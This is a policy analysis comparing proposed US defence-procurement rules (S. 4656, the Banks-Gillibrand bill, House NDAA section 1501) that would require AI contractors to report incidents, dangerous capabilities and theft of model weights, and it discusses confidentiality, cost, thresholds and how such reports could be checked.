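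The best part of the House plan is its protection for people and companies that report in good faith. They could not face adverse contract action, adverse personnel action or other retaliation "on the basis of that report alone". After the Anthropic dispute, this protection matters more to developers than it would have a year earlier. But the word "alone" leaves a gap, because an official could cite a second reason alongside the report, much as Michael's memo listed several reasons for distrusting Anthropic.

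The subcommittee wanted the programme to borrow from established safety reporting systems. American pilots can report mistakes to NASA, which removes identifying details before the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sees the reports. The FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report within ten days. Pilots trust the system partly because NASA cannot punish them. Under the House plan, by contrast, reports would go to the department that awards the contracts.

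Section 1512 of the same text would have the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer create a framework for the rapid deployment of AI models. It would cover how the department brings models onto its shared AI platforms, secures them, authorises them and governs them. The framework could also require developers to supply their test results before a model is authorised, which would give every developer that wanted a quick approval a reason to send them. The committee's summary mentions no such condition.

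### What reached the December text

In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee included a similar proposal in its version of the defence bill. A section on reviewing autonomous weapons and other AI would set up a central repository for incident reports. The bill would also create an under secretary for cyber, information and networks, who would serve as the CIO and so probably take on the CIO's part in any reporting scheme.

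The Senate committee reported its bill on June 16, and the House passed its own on July 22. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released negotiated text on December 8. The U.S. House of Representatives' draft from that day, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), had no bill number yet. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reports that both chambers released versions that day with some matters unresolved. The text therefore still needed votes in both chambers and the president's signature.

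One AI provision in the compromise, section 234, is a pilot programme for "automated data security posture management", software that finds where an organisation keeps sensitive data and who can access it. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 CITI EN BLOC 1*, a package of amendments, had included a three-year version for the Army's AI systems. The pilot could help the department protect its own data, but it does not require developers to report anything.

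The Senate committee's announcement does not list the AI provisions, and the May text does not show whether the negotiators kept the House reporting programme or the rapid deployment framework. If the reporting programme becomes law as the subcommittee proposed it, it will be section 2224b of title 10.

Division F of the compromise is the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027, which would become law with the rest. Its counterpart in the previous year's law included section 6601, which ordered NSA guidance on protecting AI from theft. An intelligence division can also set rules for agencies outside the Defense Department, such as the CIA, that S. 4656 would not cover. But a reporting duty for those agencies' AI vendors would have to be in Division F itself, because passing the division as part of the defence bill would not extend the Pentagon's contract rules to other agencies.

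### A security review before the contract

In May 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, proposed that AI companies be required to pass a security review to be eligible for government contracts. A company with poor security could not sell to the government until it had fixed the problem, whereas the congressional proposals would have companies report after the sale.

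ARI's idea would give the government its answer when it has the most bargaining power, and would avoid having to calculate damages for a late report. CMMC works similarly when a solicitation requires a certain level. The Defense Department also vets companies before giving them access to secrets, and its vetting of Anthropic took 18 months. A review that long for every new supplier would exclude most of them for several model generations, so the idea depends on having enough qualified reviewers and on reviewing a company's security as a whole instead of starting again with each model.

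Sellers would also have to be able to read the standard. Existing law on defence purchases generally requires an agency that sets a qualification requirement to justify it in writing, disclose the standard to interested companies and give them a prompt chance to meet it. The framework under section 1513 of the 2026 defence law could supply the standard, but the department has apparently not published it. Until it does, reviewers would have to write something new or use SP 800-171, which protects controlled information better than model weights.

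Passing a security review would not show what a model can do. A company might protect its model's weights well and still not disclose that the model could help design a biological weapon.

In October, ARI proposed that companies disclose the role AI plays in developing their new models. S. 4656 lists automated research towards more powerful systems among the behaviours that contractors would have to report. Agencies have a practical reason to ask for this information because, if AI does much of the work on the next model, capabilities may rise faster than their testing schedules allow for, and a flaw in one model could carry over into its successor.

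Such a disclosure would be hard to standardise. A company could count the code that AI wrote, the experiments AI ran without help or the time AI saved, and the three figures could differ widely. A contract would work better if it required every seller to report the same few measures and explain how it calculated them, rather than asking for one percentage.

### How the proposals compare

| | Banks-Gillibrand bill | S. 4656 | House section 1501, May text |
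|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | AI deals worth $100 million or more | Any agreement to supply a model that the Secretary has designated | An AI incident or vulnerability within the department |
| Content | Security practices, access to weights, incidents and concerning behaviour | Seven kinds of incident, including increased capability | Harm, near misses, breaches of approved limits and exploitable weaknesses |
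| Timing | Certificate every 90 days; 72 hours or seven days for new events | 72 hours or seven days | "Prompt" |
| Recipient | Defense Department | Under secretary for research, six other named offices and two committees of Congress | One designated official |
| Confidentiality | No details reported | Procedures to protect secrets and vulnerabilities | The same, with protection against retaliation |
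| Penalty | No details reported | None; ordinary contract remedies | None for sellers, but officials can restrict use of the system |
| Status on December 8, 2026 | Proposed in October | Referred to committee in June | Text not law; defence bill awaiting passage |

Suppose a company holds a $5 million defence contract for a designated frontier model. Its staff discover that an unreleased successor can break into fully patched phones, and a week later an intruder copies the current model's weights from a research cluster. Under S. 4656, the company would have seven days to report the new ability and 72 hours to report the theft. The Banks-Gillibrand bill would require neither report because the contract is too small. The House programme would probably not cover either event.

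Combining the proposals would work better than choosing one. S. 4656 best defines what to report, the October bill adds the regular certificate and the question about access to weights, and the House text protects those who report. ARI's review would deal with companies whose security is so poor that reporting could not make up for it.

### Trade secrets and a central file of weaknesses

Developers have good reason to worry about handing over details of their security and unreleased products. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal officials to disclose such information without legal authority, and the Freedom of Information Act exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information from public release. S. 4656 would add handling procedures and preserve existing legal privileges. It would also require little that a competitor could use to build a better model, since the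 listed contents do not include training methods or weights.

These protections are weaker inside the government. Agencies employ contractors to help run their offices, and some of those firms compete with AI developers or work for companies that do. A good clause would bar the department from sharing reports with such firms and from using the reports for any purpose other than security and safety. S. 4656 does not limit how officials may use the reports, so a negotiator could use a report of a model's failings to demand a lower price.

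Security specialists worry more about leaks. A central file describing how an intruder could steal each leading American model would be an obvious target for a foreign intelligence service, and the government has lost comparable secrets before. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published attack tools widely attributed to the NSA. Within weeks, the WannaCry attack used one of them to disable computers around the world, including in British hospitals.

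The department can reduce this danger by collecting less. Officials need to know promptly that a serious flaw exists, which models it affects and whether anyone has exploited it. They seldom need the working method before the company has fixed the flaw. A short first report could contain those facts, and cleared experts could examine the rest on the company's premises. S. 4656 would require the first report to include the means of compromise if the contractor knew it, and the report would then go to six offices. The committee could easily change this.

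Keeping no file of these reports also carries a risk. If three suppliers independently find that the same cloud software exposes their weights, none of them may realise that the problem is widespread, but somebody with all three reports could warn the others. The defence cybersecurity clause already requires suppliers to report breaches to the department within 72 hours, so the bills would extend the existing risk of holding such reports to more sensitive material.

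### Cost and the number of bidders

The large developers already run most of the tests that S. 4656 implies and publish many of the results. Reporting an important result to the department should take them little work compared with producing it. Incident reports could take much more work if the definition of an incident is too broad. S. 4656 covers "attempts" by a foreign adversary to obtain sensitive information, and it doesn't require that an attempt be serious or come close to success. A leading developer might receive such attempts by email every day. Read literally, the bill would require a report on each one within 72 hours of discovery, and officials could miss the important reports among thousands of trivial ones. The guidance must include factors for judging whether an incident is material or reportable, but Congress should put "material" into the definition itself.

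Smaller companies have more reason to complain, because a software firm that builds a designated model into a product for one Army office would be a covered contractor even if it had ten employees and knew nothing about the model's training. Such a firm could reasonably report breaches of its own systems and leave capability reports to the model's developer. The Banks-Gillibrand bill avoids this problem with its $100 million threshold. Congress could also help with the expense. The Senate committee's defence bill would give small businesses and nontraditional contractors grants for the cost of CMMC Level 2 certification.

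Some companies might stop bidding if they had to report on unreleased models. The eight companies that signed classified-network agreements in May 2026 accepted broad terms on lawful military use, which suggests that they value defence work highly but does not show how they would respond to a reporting duty. A company that volunteers bad news now risks losing work to a competitor that keeps quiet, and a rule that applied equally to all of them would at least remove that disadvantage.

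### Reports that nobody can check

All these duties depend on what the company knows and admits. The deadlines in both Senate proposals start at discovery, as they do under GSA's clause, so a developer that avoids looking will have less to report. Officials might then think a careful company is more dangerous because it reports more. Existing capability tests are also limited, so even an honest company can miss an ability that better testers would have found.

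The Defense Department has the same difficulty with contractors' cybersecurity scores. A whistleblower helped it catch MORSECORP, and AI researchers could help in a similar way, since they tend to know when a public account leaves something out. Federal law already protects defence contractors' employees from reprisals if they report certain violations connected with a contract. Making capability reports a contract duty would extend that protection to employees who report more cases of concealment, because hiding a result could then breach a legal obligation.

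Officials would still need some way to check companies' reports independently. The House programme's access to logs and model information would help with systems the department already uses. For unreleased models, a contract could require a minimum set of tests at fixed points in development and let an outside reviewer examine the full results, as METR has done with unpublished material at several companies. Without repeating every test, the reviewer could compare the report with the company's records and catch the omission of a bad result, which is probably the most tempting form of dishonesty.

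### Cheap models and companies that do not sell

A dollar threshold measures how much the department spends, which is a poor measure of how dangerous the model is. Google offered Gemini to federal agencies for 47 cents per agency, and a company could supply a frontier model to every soldier for a nominal fee without coming near $100 million. It could also split its sales among several resellers. Supporters of the threshold can reply that the department depends most on suppliers with large contracts and has the most leverage over them. That is a good reason to impose the expensive duties, such as the 90-day certificate, only on large contractors, but it does not justify excusing small ones from reporting the theft of their model weights.

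S. 4656 relies on designation to deal with price. Congress could make designation harder to neglect by requiring the Secretary to publish a first list of designated models within 90 days and to give reasons for leaving out any model that the NSA had labelled a covered frontier model. The Secretary would need another test for biology, which the NSA's label does not cover.

General regulation, such as that proposed in the FRONTIER Act, could instead cover developers that never sign a government contract. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, reported in August that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted a committee to take up the bill in September and add language on containing AI systems.
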